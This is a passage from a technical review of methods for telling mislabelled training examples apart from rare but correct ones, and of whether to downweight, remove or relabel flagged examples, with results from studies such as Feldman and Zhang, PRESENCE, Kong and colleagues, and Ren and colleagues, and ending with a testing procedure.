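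Closer inspection could still expose the mislabelled cat, because the dataset has plenty of correctly labelled cats, but it can't expose a mislabelled singleton. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. Half of all cases come from about n subpopulations, each with a frequency near 1/(2n). The other half come from a vast number of subpopulations so small that none is likely to appear again.

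With 50,000 training examples, about 15,000 of the singletons would come from the larger subpopulations and about 25,000 from the tiny ones. Dropping the 25,000 would barely reduce accuracy, while dropping all 40,000 could reduce it by up to 15 percentage points. But a learner can't tell the two kinds apart, because the training set contains no other examples from a singleton's subpopulation.

*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of memorisation, reports that useful and useless examples from the tail both have high self-influence, but only the useful ones have high cross-influence on some test example. Separating them therefore requires information from outside the training set, such as held-out data or a person's judgement.

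### Testing on held-out examples

Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the affected test images depended on only one training image, including 774 of the 888 in CIFAR-100.

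They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set, and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in those pairs it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Feldman's theory predicts this pattern, since each memorised image mainly helps the network classify the few images that resemble it.

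The size of the drop somewhat overstates the support for the theory, for two reasons. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images by their effect on the same test images they used to measure the drop. Also, the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are artefacts of how people collected the data. However, more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those were similar images from different sources.

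A high cross-influence is good evidence that a flagged example is worth keeping, but a low one is much weaker evidence against it, because the validation set may contain no examples from the same subpopulation. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a validation set of 10,000, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 150,000 validation examples. Most legitimate singletons would therefore look useless in this test.

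The test also takes thousands of training runs. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster, training the network once on everything and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. It found 38 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining. The earlier layers, trained on every image, had already placed most memorised images close to others with the same label. Scores computed from the last layer of a finished network, as in most of the gradient methods, may miss memorised images for the same reason. Usynin and colleagues recommend measuring memorisation by full retraining when there is enough computing power.

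### Learning late and forgetting quickly

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, propose a test that needs far fewer runs. They split the training set in half and train a network on the first half until it classifies every example there correctly. An example's learning time is the epoch after which the network always classifies it correctly. They then continue training the network on the second half only. A first-half example's forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

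Networks tend to learn both mislabelled and rare examples late, but if a network is trained on one half of the data and then on the other, it forgets the mislabelled ones faster. If the first half contains a cat labelled "dog", the second half has many correctly labelled cats, and training on them soon changes the prediction back to "cat". If an example is the only one of its kind, the second half has nothing resembling it, so the network's prediction for it changes more slowly. Maini and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model in which the subpopulations are unrelated and the second half contains no errors or rare examples. With unlimited training on the second half, the model forgets both kinds, so the difference is temporary.

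They tested detection by randomly changing 10% of the labels. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for three of their five image datasets. "Accuracy over training" counts the epochs in which the network gets an example right, and "confidence over training" adds up the probability it assigns to the label.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
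| Accuracy over training | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence over training | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Maini and colleagues describe forgetting time as better than all the alternatives on every dataset, but in their results confidence over training was slightly better on CIFAR10, and accuracy over training was better on CIFAR100. The combination was best on all three datasets.

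Their removal experiments on CIFAR10 give more evidence about rare cases. Removing the images the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing images at random, so many of those images were valuable. Removing the images it forgot first improved accuracy when the labels were noisy, and lowered it less than random removal did when the labels were clean. The ten quickly forgotten sentences they list from a set of film reviews were all mislabelled.

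They also built a version of CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subgroups, ranging from 500 images down to 32. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, while forgetting time barely did. This is encouraging, but even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images in each half, so the second half still contained related images. The experiment therefore doesn't test singletons, and neither does the synthetic data on which they compare rare and mislabelled examples, because all the mislabelled examples there come from common subpopulations. A mislabelled singleton has no correctly labelled relatives to counteract its label, so the network would presumably forget it as slowly as a legitimate one.

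Forgetting time can also flag legitimate cases, because it picks out examples that conflict with the dominant pattern, whether or not their labels are wrong. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, and among the first images it forgot were aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. As they point out, this helps reveal that the network relies on the background. But someone using the same score to clean the data would have deleted correctly labelled photographs that could teach the network not to rely on the background.

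The ranking is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between runs that differ only in their random seed, compared with 0.52 for learning time. But it depends on the learning rate in the second stage, because the network forgets nothing if the rate is too low and everything if it is too high.

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, try to separate mislabelled images from hard but correctly labelled ones by tracking how the network's confidence changes within a single training run. They note that both kinds of image can have equally high loss early in training, so any loss threshold either discards hard images or admits errors. They report that tracking confidence improves existing methods for training on noisy labels.

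One apparent measurement of this confusion is probably a mistake. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, *LiLAW* (2025) reports that one of its own scores has an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.31. The paper takes this to mean that the score also ranks hard, correct examples highly. However, the lowest precision-recall area that any ranking can produce in this setting is 0.307, which results from putting every clean example first. The precision calculation most likely reversed the ranking.

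### Influence on each class

An ordinary influence score adds up a training example's effect on all the validation examples. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) computes the effect on each class separately, so every training example gets one number per class. A positive number means the example lowers the loss on that class.

An error should hurt every class, while a correct example near a boundary should help its own class at the expense of another. Nahin and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 300 points in each of two classes, after flipping the labels of 70 points. In a logistic regression, the mislabelled points had negative influence on both classes, and most of the others helped one class and hurt the other. A second dataset had no wrong labels, but a straight line couldn't separate its classes. There, the examples'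 influences on the two classes lay roughly along a line, so that a gain for one class was a loss for the other. The most influential points were near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. An ordinary influence score might well flag these points even though they are correctly labelled.

One study on image and text data estimated influences with EK-FAC, removed the 10% of examples that most helped or most hurt a given class, and retrained. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in accuracy across classes was above 0.8. The estimates therefore predicted accuracy well when thousands of examples were removed at once, but this doesn't establish that the individual examples with negative influence on every class are errors.

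Classes are also much broader than subpopulations. Training on a photograph of a rare breed might slightly worsen predictions for the common breeds in the validation set. If that set has no photographs of the rare breed, nothing offsets the harm, and the training photograph would look just like an error.

### Fresh labels and human review

The most direct test is to have people relabel the flagged examples without seeing the original labels. In the screening example, they would check 1,920 examples and find 450 errors, or 4.3 checks per error, compared with 100 if they checked examples at random. If they never made mistakes, all 1,000 flagged rare cases would stay in the training set with the right labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes perfect relabelling so that it can compare the detectors alone.

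Real reviewers make mistakes, and the flagged examples are harder than average. The screening example has 500 wrong labels before review. The table shows how many would remain after one reviewer checks the list and replaces every label they disagree with.

| Reviewer's error rate | Errors not flagged | Flagged errors still wrong | New errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
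| 5% on everything | 50 | 23 | 74 | 146 |
| 17% on everything | 50 | 77 | 250 | 376 |
| 40% on rare cases, 5% on the rest | 50 | 23 | 424 | 496 |

The 17% is the error rate of a single annotator in CIFAR-10N. In the last row, the review has almost no overall benefit and moves most of the errors into the rare cases, where there are few other examples to offset them. For rare cases, it is probably worth paying experts, or at least requiring several reviewers to agree before changing a label.

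The mix of errors and rare cases also varies a lot between datasets. Errors far outnumbered hard images in Guo's ImageNet study, but those images weren't in the training data, so the networks hadn't memorised them. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred flagged examples would show the mix in a particular dataset with fairly little effort.

### Harm to minority groups

Deleting the flagged examples without these tests can reduce accuracy most on minority groups. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter that removes highly memorised examples during training. The task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and most digits in each class have one colour while a minority have the other. The filter removed more of the minority examples, and accuracy fell more on the minority groups.

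With minorities of 25% and no filter, the paper also measured how easily an attacker could tell that a planted example had been in the training data. The measure was 1.145 when the planted example belonged to a minority group and 0.043 for a majority group. Minority examples are more memorised, so the paper calls the filter's bias "in some sense definitional". Any filter that targets memorisation will have much the same bias.

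Most other measurements come from data pruning, which removes a large part of a dataset to make training faster. This evidence is indirect, because many pruning methods discard easy examples and keep hard ones, the opposite of removing outliers. But it shows that average accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested a method called Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the examples whose label probability fluctuates most during training. The method had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one network, but when it kept only 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to remove the most images from the classes on which the network was already least accurate.

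*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) reports worst-group accuracy for several methods, treating each class as a group. The table shows the results for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 13 categories of 381 to 196,613 images each. TDDS selects examples once, based on how the network responded to them during an earlier training run. The random method draws a new subset every epoch.

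| Method | Share removed | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full dataset | 0% | 69.7% | 83.6% |
| TDDS | 50% | 49.3% | 80.3% |
| Random | 50% | 63.0% | 81.9% |
| RCAP | 50% | 66.4% | 84.3% |
| TDDS | 90% | 0.0% | 63.2% |
| Random | 90% | 0.7% | 70.3% |
| RCAP | 90% | 68.5% | 83.0% |

With half the data removed, TDDS lost 3 points on average and 20 points in the worst group. Random removal also hurt the worst group, so part of the harm comes from having fewer examples of a small category, but the subset TDDS selected did much more damage than the random one.

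RCAP avoids most of the loss by setting a quota for each class in every epoch, with larger quotas for classes with a higher total loss. It favors high-loss examples within each class, but it caps the loss so that likely label errors don't dominate. Vysogorets and colleagues base each class's quota on its error rate on validation data and remove examples at random within the class. When they removed half of CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

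Removing legitimate examples doesn't always make the retrained model worse. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports that its method also removes ambiguous but correctly labelled images, and argues that retraining can still improve the model because these images are confusing cases near the decision boundary. This may well be true of average accuracy, but the average on iNaturalist also looked tolerable after TDDS removed 50% of the examples, even though the worst group had lost 20 points.

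A simple safeguard is to cap how many examples can be removed. *Geometric Manifold Rectification for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) does this for datasets with a small minority class. Its method removes a minority example only if the neighbouring examples point to the majority class with more than 70% confidence. It never removes more than 10% of the minority class, and it skips cleaning if that class has fewer than 10 examples. In the screening example, a 10% cap would limit the loss to 250 rare cases instead of 1,000. But applying the cap requires knowing which examples are rare. Class labels are enough when the minority is a whole class, but they don't identify rare subpopulations within a class.

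## Downweighting, removing or relabelling the flagged examples

Once a score has flagged some examples, we can leave them alone, remove them, multiply their loss by a fixed factor, set each one's weight from its score, or change their labels. Statisticians have set weights from scores in regression for decades, and this method is a good starting point because removal and fixed factors are simple versions of it.

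### Huber's weights

In least squares, a point pulls on the fitted line in proportion to its residual, so a point ten times as far from the line pulls ten times as hard. Peter Huber introduced a regression method in 1973 that limits this pull. Let r be a point's residual divided by an estimate of the typical residual size. The point's weight is then

w = 1 if |r| < c, and w = c/|r| otherwise

With the usual cutoff c = 1.345, a point with r = 1 keeps its full weight, one with r = 2.69 gets half, and one with r = 13.45 gets a tenth. Beyond the cutoff, the weight times the residual always equals c, so moving a point further from the line no longer increases its pull on the fit. Because the weights depend on the residuals and the residuals depend on the fit, the software alternates between fitting the line and recomputing the weights until both stop changing.

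*The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, documentation for the statistics package SAS, lists ten such weight functions. The bisquare function falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff, and another gives every point a weight of 1 or 0, which is trimming. On normally distributed data without outliers, the default cutoffs give the estimates 95% efficiency, which means that using the weights loses about as much precision as discarding 5% of the data.

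SAS warns that these estimates aren't robust to high-leverage points, as in the five-point regression. With the scale set from the median absolute residual, Huber's method gives (10,0) a weight of 1 because its residual is small. It downweights (4,4) to 0.84, and the slope stays at −0.2. Weights based on residuals, or on loss in a neural network, only help with outliers that the model fits poorly.

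Weights based on leverage or influence could single out (10,0), but its weight would have to be very small. Even a weight of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.87, while removing the point gives a slope of 1.

### What each choice does to errors and rare cases

In the previous section's screening example, the score flagged 450 of the 500 errors, 1,000 of the 2,500 correctly labelled rare cases and 470 typical examples. The table shows the share of total training weight that then falls on the errors and on the rare cases.

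| Treatment of the 1,920 flagged examples | Weight on errors | Weight on correctly labelled rare cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave alone | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Remove | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Flip every label (two classes) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Have perfect reviewers relabel them | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Multiply by 5 | 4.0% | 11.3% |

Downweighting all flagged examples by the same factor removes 2.2 units of weight from rare cases for each unit it removes from errors, whatever the factor. Continuous weights improve this ratio only if errors have higher scores than rare cases, and we gave reasons in the previous section to doubt that errors usually do.

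Downweighting by a fixed factor is still useful when we're unsure about the flagged examples, since wrongly downweighting an example does less harm than wrongly removing it. Removal is simple, speeds up training and makes sense when most of the flagged examples are errors. Relabelling is the only option that can recover information from a mislabelled example, but it does the most harm when the original label was right.

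### When removal helps

Bejan and colleagues removed the examples with the highest self-influence from several language datasets and retrained. The largest gain came from Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web. Keeping only the 10% with the lowest self-influence raised the BLEU translation score on news articles from 21.4 to 30.5. The model used to compute self-influence had been trained on cleaner translation data, so self-influence probably also measured how much a sentence pair differed from that data.

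Cleaner datasets gave different results. On the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, removing 10% of the training examples lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0 to 63.1 on the dataset's own test questions. Removing 5% raised the score on questions from a different dataset, TriviaQA, from 20.6 to 23.5. For models trained on TriviaQA, whose questions were carefully written by trivia enthusiasts, removing 10% lowered the score from 80.2 to 77.0.

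Bejan and colleagues suggest that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same systematic errors, so a model that has learned those errors scores well on it. If so, the usual test set understates the benefit of cleaning. But on TriviaQA, the simpler explanation is that the removed examples were good.

They also tried a method that keeps every example. It sorts the examples into bins by self-influence, and an algorithm chooses which bin to draw each batch from based on how much the network is learning. This method scored 31.4 on Paracrawl, 64.3 on Natural Questions and 70.6 on a dataset of toxic comments, where ordinary training scored 67.4. On the toxic comments, the algorithm drew heavily on the bin with the highest self-influence throughout training, so downweighting outliers can't explain that gain.

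### PRESENCE

Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, set weights continuously while the model trains. Their method, PRESENCE, scores each part of a batch at every step and uses the scores to weight the gradients:

1. Compute each part's self-influence sᵢ, which is the squared length of its gradient in the first layer of the model's encoder and the first layer of its decoder.
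2. Standardise the scores within the batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Turn them into weights that add up to one, wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ).
4. Update the model with the weighted sum of the gradients.

The constant τ is the temperature, which multiplies the score here, while most formulas of this kind divide by it. A positive τ favours high scores and a negative τ favours low ones. Thakkar and colleagues use τ = 1 for the first 100,000 steps and τ = −1 for the remaining 900,000. They reason that a large gradient early in training indicates something new to learn, but in a well-trained model it often indicates noise.

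Suppose a batch has four parts with scores 1, 1, 1 and 5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the standardised scores are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73.

| Temperature | Weight of each ordinary part | Weight of the outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The outlier gets about three times its normal weight early in training and about an eighth of it later.

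Because PRESENCE standardises the scores, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 500 give exactly the same weights as 1, 1, 1 and 5, or 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. It can therefore give a slightly unusual example in a fairly uniform batch the same weight as a gross outlier, whereas Huber's weights leave ordinary points at full weight.

PRESENCE also doesn't weight individual texts. The smaller model's batches of 1,024 texts were split into eight parts and the larger model's batches of 512 into four, so each weight covered 128 texts. One corrupted text has only a small effect on its part's score, and downweighting that part also downweights the other 127 texts.

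### The mT5 results

Thakkar and colleagues tested PRESENCE on mT5, a multilingual language model that they trained on web text. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks in English only, then measured its performance in other languages. The first three tasks in the table are question answering. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in WikiAnn, it finds names.

| Task | Base model | Base with PRESENCE | Large model | Large with PRESENCE |
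| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XQuAD | 72.9 | 74.1 | 64.2 | 77.8 |
| MLQA | 64.7 | 65.4 | 51.6 | 70.4 |
| TyDi QA | 49.2 | 53.2 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| XNLI | 74.2 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| WikiAnn | 43.3 | 43.4 | 38.7 | 39.2 |

PRESENCE improved every score, by an average of 1.2 points for the base model and 9.4 points for the large one. Thakkar and colleagues think the larger model may produce more reliable self-influence scores. But the ordinary large model unexpectedly did worse than the ordinary base model on four of the five tasks, so its training probably went badly, perhaps because its batches were half the size. PRESENCE may have mainly stabilized a poor training run, so the base model's smaller gains are better evidence of what reweighting does.

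The evidence for the two-stage schedule is also mixed. It was compared with using one temperature throughout in shorter runs of 200,000 steps. With training data translated into the target languages, XNLI accuracy was 76.8% with ordinary training, 78.8% when always favouring high scores (outliers), 79.1% when always favouring low scores and 79.5% with both stages. Favouring outliers and disfavouring them both helped by about two points, so most of the gain can't come from the direction of the weighting. With English-only fine-tuning, the two-stage model scored 46.5 on TyDi QA, below the 49.1 of ordinary training.

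The evidence from filtering is cleaner. Thakkar and colleagues trained a scoring model, used it to drop the highest-scoring texts from a larger collection, and trained a new base model on the rest. This model did better on all five tasks than one trained on randomly selected texts, for example scoring 51.6 rather than 49.1 on TyDi QA and 44.6 rather than 41.4 on WikiAnn. Dropping the lowest-scoring texts instead gave worse results than random selection on all five tasks, including 37.4 on WikiAnn. So the scores do separate better text from worse, at least on average. PRESENCE, which needs no separate scoring model, did about as well as filtering in runs of the same length, but it made training about 30% slower.

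### Changing the labels

*Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) uses influence functions to choose which labels to change. The method estimates each training example's effect on the loss on a clean validation set, flags the examples whose removal should lower that loss, then relabels them and continues training.

With two classes, relabelling means flipping the label. If the model gives the current label a probability P, flipping it replaces the example's gradient g with −g × P/(1 − P), which points in the opposite direction. So if removing the example should help, flipping its label should help more. The predicted benefit is twice that of removal at P = 0.5 and ten times at P = 0.9. With more classes, relabelling can instead change the example's loss from −log P to −log(1 − P), which trains the network to predict any label except the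 original one.

Kong and colleagues prove that relabelling works better than removal, but their proof assumes that the estimated influences are accurate and add up across examples. The proof also covers flagged examples that were correctly labelled. Flipping the label of a rare but legitimate example makes the label wrong, and the only safeguard in the proof is that the harm would appear in the validation results, which can't happen if the validation set contains no similar examples.

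In one experiment, they measured the downside of relabelling. They trained a logistic regression on 11,684 images to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and varied the threshold for relabelling.

| Share of labels flipped beforehand | Images relabelled | Test loss without relabelling | Test loss with relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 71 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0% | 530 | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 1,721 | 0.257 | 0.032 |
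| 50% | 4,139 | 0.694 | 0.052 |

On clean data, relabelling 4.5% of the images more than tripled the loss. On noisy data, relabelling helped greatly, though the task is easy and influence functions work well for this model.

Results on neural networks were less consistent. For a convolutional network on CIFAR10, relabelling lowered the test loss from 0.774 to 0.605, while removing the same kind of examples raised it slightly, to 0.786. For a smaller network, relabelling raised the loss from 1.16 to 1.26. Finding the examples took 7 to 9 hours on CIFAR10, so Kong and colleagues also tried relabelling the examples with the highest loss in each batch, which can be found in less than a second.

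That version directly tests relabelling against removal, because one of the baselines trains the same network on only the low-loss examples. With 40% of the CIFAR10 labels wrong, accuracy was 55.6% for ordinary training, 70.9% after dropping the high-loss examples, and 77.3% after relabelling them. The relabelling method needs an estimate of the share of wrong labels to decide how many to change.

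### Learning the weights from clean data

Scores like self-influence measure how unusual an example is, which is only indirectly related to whether it helps training. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) instead chooses weights that should lower the loss on a small, clean validation set. At every training step, the method estimates how much the validation loss would fall if each example in the batch got slightly more weight. To first order, this is proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient with the average validation gradient. The method sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. If four examples have dot products of 3, 1, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

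This is TracIn's influence on a validation set, recomputed at every step. It roughly triples training time.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR images with 40% of the labels replaced at random, using 1,000 clean images. On CIFAR10, ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy and their method reached 86.9%, but assigning random weights at every step, with about half of them zero, reached 86.1%. Nearly all of the gain on CIFAR10 therefore came from regularisation (anything that stops the network from fitting its training data too closely) rather than from identifying the bad labels. The method had a clearer advantage on CIFAR100, with 61.3% against 58.0% for random weights.

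Random weights didn't work as well when all the wrong labels pointed to a single class. On CIFAR10 they reached 69.5% accuracy, while the learned weights reached 86.7% with only ten clean images per class. Fine-tuning an ordinary network on those clean images, after stopping its training early, reached 85.2%. Access to clean data therefore explains much of the gain over random weights, though the learned weights were still 1.5 points better than fine-tuning.

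Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of method in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, for very wide networks whose inputs separate clearly by class. They find that training has three phases. First, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of mislabelled examples fall to zero. The weights then stay there while the network learns the clean set. Once the network has fitted the clean set, the validation gradient almost vanishes, so approximation errors start to dominate the updates and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

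A simpler proposed method compares an example's features with those of 2,000 clean images, and raises the example's weight if the images it resembles have the same label. The table compares its test accuracy with that of ordinary training and FINE, the strongest competitor overall on these datasets.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Ordinary training | FINE | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
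| CIFAR10, 20% random | 87.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR10, 50% random | 78.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR10, 40% between similar classes | 85.0 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR100, 20% random | 58.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR100, 50% random | 42.5 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR100, 40% between similar classes | 42.7 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

On Clothing1M, a collection of shopping images with natural label errors, the method reached 74.2% accuracy, against 68.9% for ordinary training and 73.3% for the best competitor. This gain on real errors is much smaller than the best gains on artificial ones. FINE doesn't need a clean set, so part of the advantage comes from the extra information that a clean set provides.

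### Why the weights may stop mattering

Downweighting can fail even when the weights are correct. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough epochs most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

A small linear model shows how this happens. It predicts θ·x using three parameters that start at zero, and its two training examples are the input (1,0,1) with target 1 and the input (0,1,1) with target −1. Many values of θ fit both examples exactly, but gradient descent can only add multiples of the two inputs to θ, and the only such combination that fits both is θ = (1,−1,0). Giving the second example a weight of 0.01 doesn't change this endpoint, but the model takes nearly 70 times as long to get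 there. A weight of exactly zero changes the result to θ = (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 0.5 for the second example instead of −1.

For classifiers, the effect of the weights fades in a slightly different way. When a network is confident about an example, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the log-odds of the label, so multiplying the loss by 1/256 is like adding 5.5 to m. This is a big change when the log-odds are around 5, but a small one once long training has pushed them to 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

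Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broader version for networks with more parameters than they need. Under standard losses, a wide class of reweighting methods ends up with much the same solution as ordinary unweighted training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), and so may not improve on it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the proof assumes that every weight settles at a value above zero. The result therefore doesn't cover removal or methods that drive the weights of bad examples to zero and keep them there.

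We can make positive weights matter by stopping training early, before the network fits the downweighted examples, or by using weight decay, which keeps the log-odds from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds batch normalisation to the partial remedies. With weight decay, the effect of a weight of 0.1 depends on the amount of decay, so we have to tune the two together.

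The objection matters most for image classifiers like those in many of these experiments, which reach almost 100% training accuracy. If such a network trains to the end with mild weights, it will still learn the rare cases and memorise the errors, as it would without the weights. The objection probably matters less for language models like mT5, which train on far more text than they can fit exactly.

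### The opposite advice

Some researchers recommend giving high-loss examples more weight. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with much more weight on them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs a group label for every training example, and keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both methods are meant to improve worst-group accuracy, and both need strong weight decay or early stopping because the effect of upweighting examples fades during training, as the effect of downweighting does.

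Giving hard examples more weight makes sense when their labels are correct. A network can often get high average accuracy from a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. It then misclassifies cows on beaches, which are the examples that could teach it to look at the animal. These images get influence scores like those of mislabelled examples. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* uses this similarity, applying influence functions to find examples that go against a dataset's shortcut.

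Ren and colleagues note that the two approaches contradict each other, because methods for noisy labels favour low-loss examples while methods for imbalanced classes favour high-loss ones. They argue that when a dataset has both problems, there is no right way to weight its examples without an unbiased set of examples that defines what the model should be good at.

In the screening example, multiplying the flagged examples' weights by 5 raises the share of weight on rare cases from 5% to 11%, but also quadruples the share on errors. Whether that's worthwhile depends mostly on these conditions.

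| Condition | Favours downweighting or removal | Favours upweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Many errors, from cheap annotation or the web | Carefully checked |
| Flagged examples on inspection | Mostly wrong | Mostly rare but correct |
| Goal | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| Group labels | None | Available, at least for validation data |
| Possible attackers | Could add training examples | Couldn't |

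The last row is based on the finding by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues that upweighting minority examples can also amplify the effect of poisoned examples. If a dataset has both many errors and important rare groups, it is probably best to correct the labels before upweighting. RCAP offers a compromise by favouring high-loss examples only up to a cap.

### Culling and adversarial inputs

Most of these studies measure resistance to bad labels, but *Less is More* (Liu, Chen and Chen, 2018) measures stability at test time. Liu, Chen and Chen removed outliers from training sets of handwritten digits and house numbers to make networks more robust to adversarial inputs. They chose the outliers by confidence, not influence. In one version, they trained a network on all the images and dropped those whose labels it gave a low probability. In another, for the handwritten digits only, they used a network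 trained on computer fonts, and so dropped digits that didn't look like print.

The digit networks trained on the remaining images classified more adversarial images correctly as the culling became stricter. On both datasets, a stronger attack had to change the images more to fool the networks. These gains came with some loss of ordinary accuracy, as the house-number results show.

| Minimum confidence to keep an image | Images kept | Test accuracy |
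| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40,556 | 94.3% |
| 0.7 | 39,330 | 93.7% |
| 0.9 | 38,153 | 92.7% |
| 0.99 | 34,408 | 91.3% |
| 0.999 | 28,420 | 89.4% |

Confidence in the label ranks whole images in the same order as FI, so Liu and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing Shu and Zhu's suggestion that downweighting outliers may increase robustness. The result partly supports that suggestion. It also fits the long-tail argument, since removing outliers lowered accuracy on ordinary images. However, Liu and colleagues didn't compare the culled networks with ones trained on random subsets of the same size, so it's unclear how much of either effect comes from which images were removed.

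Liu and colleagues also used culling to detect attacks. They ran each input through both the original network and the culled one, and rejected it if the two outputs differed too much. This caught 99.3% of the stronger attack's images on handwritten digits, where it accepted 98% of normal images, and 94.7% on house numbers. It caught only 34% of the images from a weaker attack with five steps, but the culled network classified nearly all of those correctly. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector. The paper leaves attackers who do know about it to future work. Many defences fail once an attacker designs inputs to get past them, so these detection rates are probably optimistic.

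The word "robust" therefore refers to different measurements in different studies:

| Study | Treatment | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Continuous weights, filtering | Performance on later tasks and in other languages |
| Bejan and colleagues | Removal, learned schedule | Accuracy on similar and on different datasets |
| Kong and colleagues | Relabelling | Test loss and accuracy, with and without wrong labels |
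| Ren and colleagues | Learned weights | Accuracy with wrong labels or imbalanced classes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned weights | Accuracy with wrong labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Removal | Stability under attack, detection of attacks |

None of these studies reports worst-group accuracy as a main result. A gain in one row is weak evidence for a gain in another, and Liu and colleagues found that one kind of performance can improve while another gets worse.

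### A procedure for testing a treatment

The weaknesses in these studies suggest how to test a treatment on a new dataset.

1. **Set aside test data first.** Check its labels by hand and don't use it for any choice. Validation data that helps to choose the weights stops being a fair test. With 100 validation images, Kong and colleagues' relabelled model had a validation loss of 0.07 and a test loss of 0.34.
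2. **Tune the ordinary model properly.** Give it weight decay and early stopping, using the validation data. Otherwise the treatment may win only because it regularises the network, as Ren and colleagues' random weights did.
3. **Inspect a few hundred flagged examples.** If most are wrong, try removal or relabelling. If most are rare but correct, leave them alone or try upweighting.
4. **Fix the budgets in advance.** Removing 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% would be a reasonable range. Compare methods at the same budget, because the number removed can matter more than the method, as it did in the Outlier Gradient Analysis results.
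5. **Run the simple baselines.** Remove the same number of examples at random from each class, and remove the same number by loss alone. For a weighting method, also shuffle its weights between examples. If the shuffled weights do as well, the scores aren't contributing anything.
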